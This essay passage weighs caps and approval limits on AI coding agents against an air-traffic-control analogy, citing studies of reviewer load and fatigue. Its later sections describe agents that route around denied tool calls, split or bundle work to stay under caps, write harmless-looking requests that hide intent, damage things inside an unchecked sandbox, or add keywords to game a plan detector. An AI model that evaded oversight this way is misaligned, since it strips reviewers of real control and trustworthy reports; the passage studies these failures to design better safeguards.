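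Unlike an aircraft, an agent can use the explanation. When OpenAI's automated reviewer denies an action, it gives Codex the reason, and Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex then found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Dao and colleagues recommended flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that lack a plan. They found that size and planning are related to review effort and to agents abandoning their work, but they did not test whether the policy helps.

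### The case for simple caps

A cap on turns or spending needs no weights, no reviewers' ratings and no judgment about what the agent intends. It reliably stops an agent that would otherwise repeat the same failed step all night. The user can understand it in advance, and an agent cannot get past it with a persuasive explanation. Anthropic recommends a budget as a default for agents in regular use.

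Counts are also useful for protecting reviewers. He and colleagues showed that the load had doubled using only the number of pull requests and the number of reviewers. Without knowing which pull requests were hardest, a company could limit how many may wait for each reviewer and stop agents from opening more until reviewers catch up. This is an inference from the overload they measured, since the company they studied did not try such a limit.

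A limit on approval requests also has some support. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each one after that, to a minimum of 20 percent. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. The benefit follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and the simulation does not show that people do. The decline from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers is at least consistent with that assumption.

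Such a limit would help only if the agent stopped, or stayed inside a sandbox, once it ran out of requests, because continuing without asking would remove the protection. Deciding which actions need a request would still require some judgment of risk. A sensible design would therefore combine a sandbox, a plain cap on volume and a few warning signs such as irreversibility, without adding them into one score. No study has compared this combination with a full index.

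Removing one limit can also shift review work to other people. Anthropic reported that business customers who adopted its automatic mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Part of that difference may be because more productive users adopted the mode. To the extent that the mode caused the increase, users answer fewer permission requests but their colleagues have more finished code to review.

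### Where the comparison with air traffic fails

A supervisor can usually stop an agent in the middle of a task and return to it the next day, but an airliner has to keep moving, so a traffic manager must act before a sector fills. Forecasting is therefore much less important for agents, and a strict limit is less disruptive, since it usually only delays work. However, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and an email cannot be recalled once sent. Companies may also choose not to wait. The company that He and colleagues studied kept merging code at nearly the same rate while human review became thinner.

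Aircraft are also separate objects that anyone can count, whereas an agent can divide its work in many ways. It can bundle fifty operations into one script to stay under an action cap, or split a 1,000-line change into ten 100-line pull requests to stay under a size limit, leaving the reviewer to work out how they fit together. An agent can do this without intending to deceive. When Anthropic's software denies a tool call, the model typically tries another approach, and some of those approaches will happen to be ones the rule does not cover. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then carried on in a different way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended boundary.

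A limit on agents therefore has to apply to effects, such as files deleted or accounts changed, because the agent controls how many commands it uses to produce them. Software can measure some effects by first running the work in a copy of the system, but it cannot easily do this for actions that affect anything outside the system, such as a payment or a message to a customer.

An agent can also make its work look easier to approve than it is. Trębacz and colleagues warned that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that appears harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where their reviewer does not check. Even an agent with no hidden intentions may become good at producing approvable work if developers train or instruct it to get its work approved. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request if its description included a plan, which their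 software detected by searching for words such as "plan:" and "steps:". If an index gave a lower score to work with a plan, an agent could get that score by adding one of those words.
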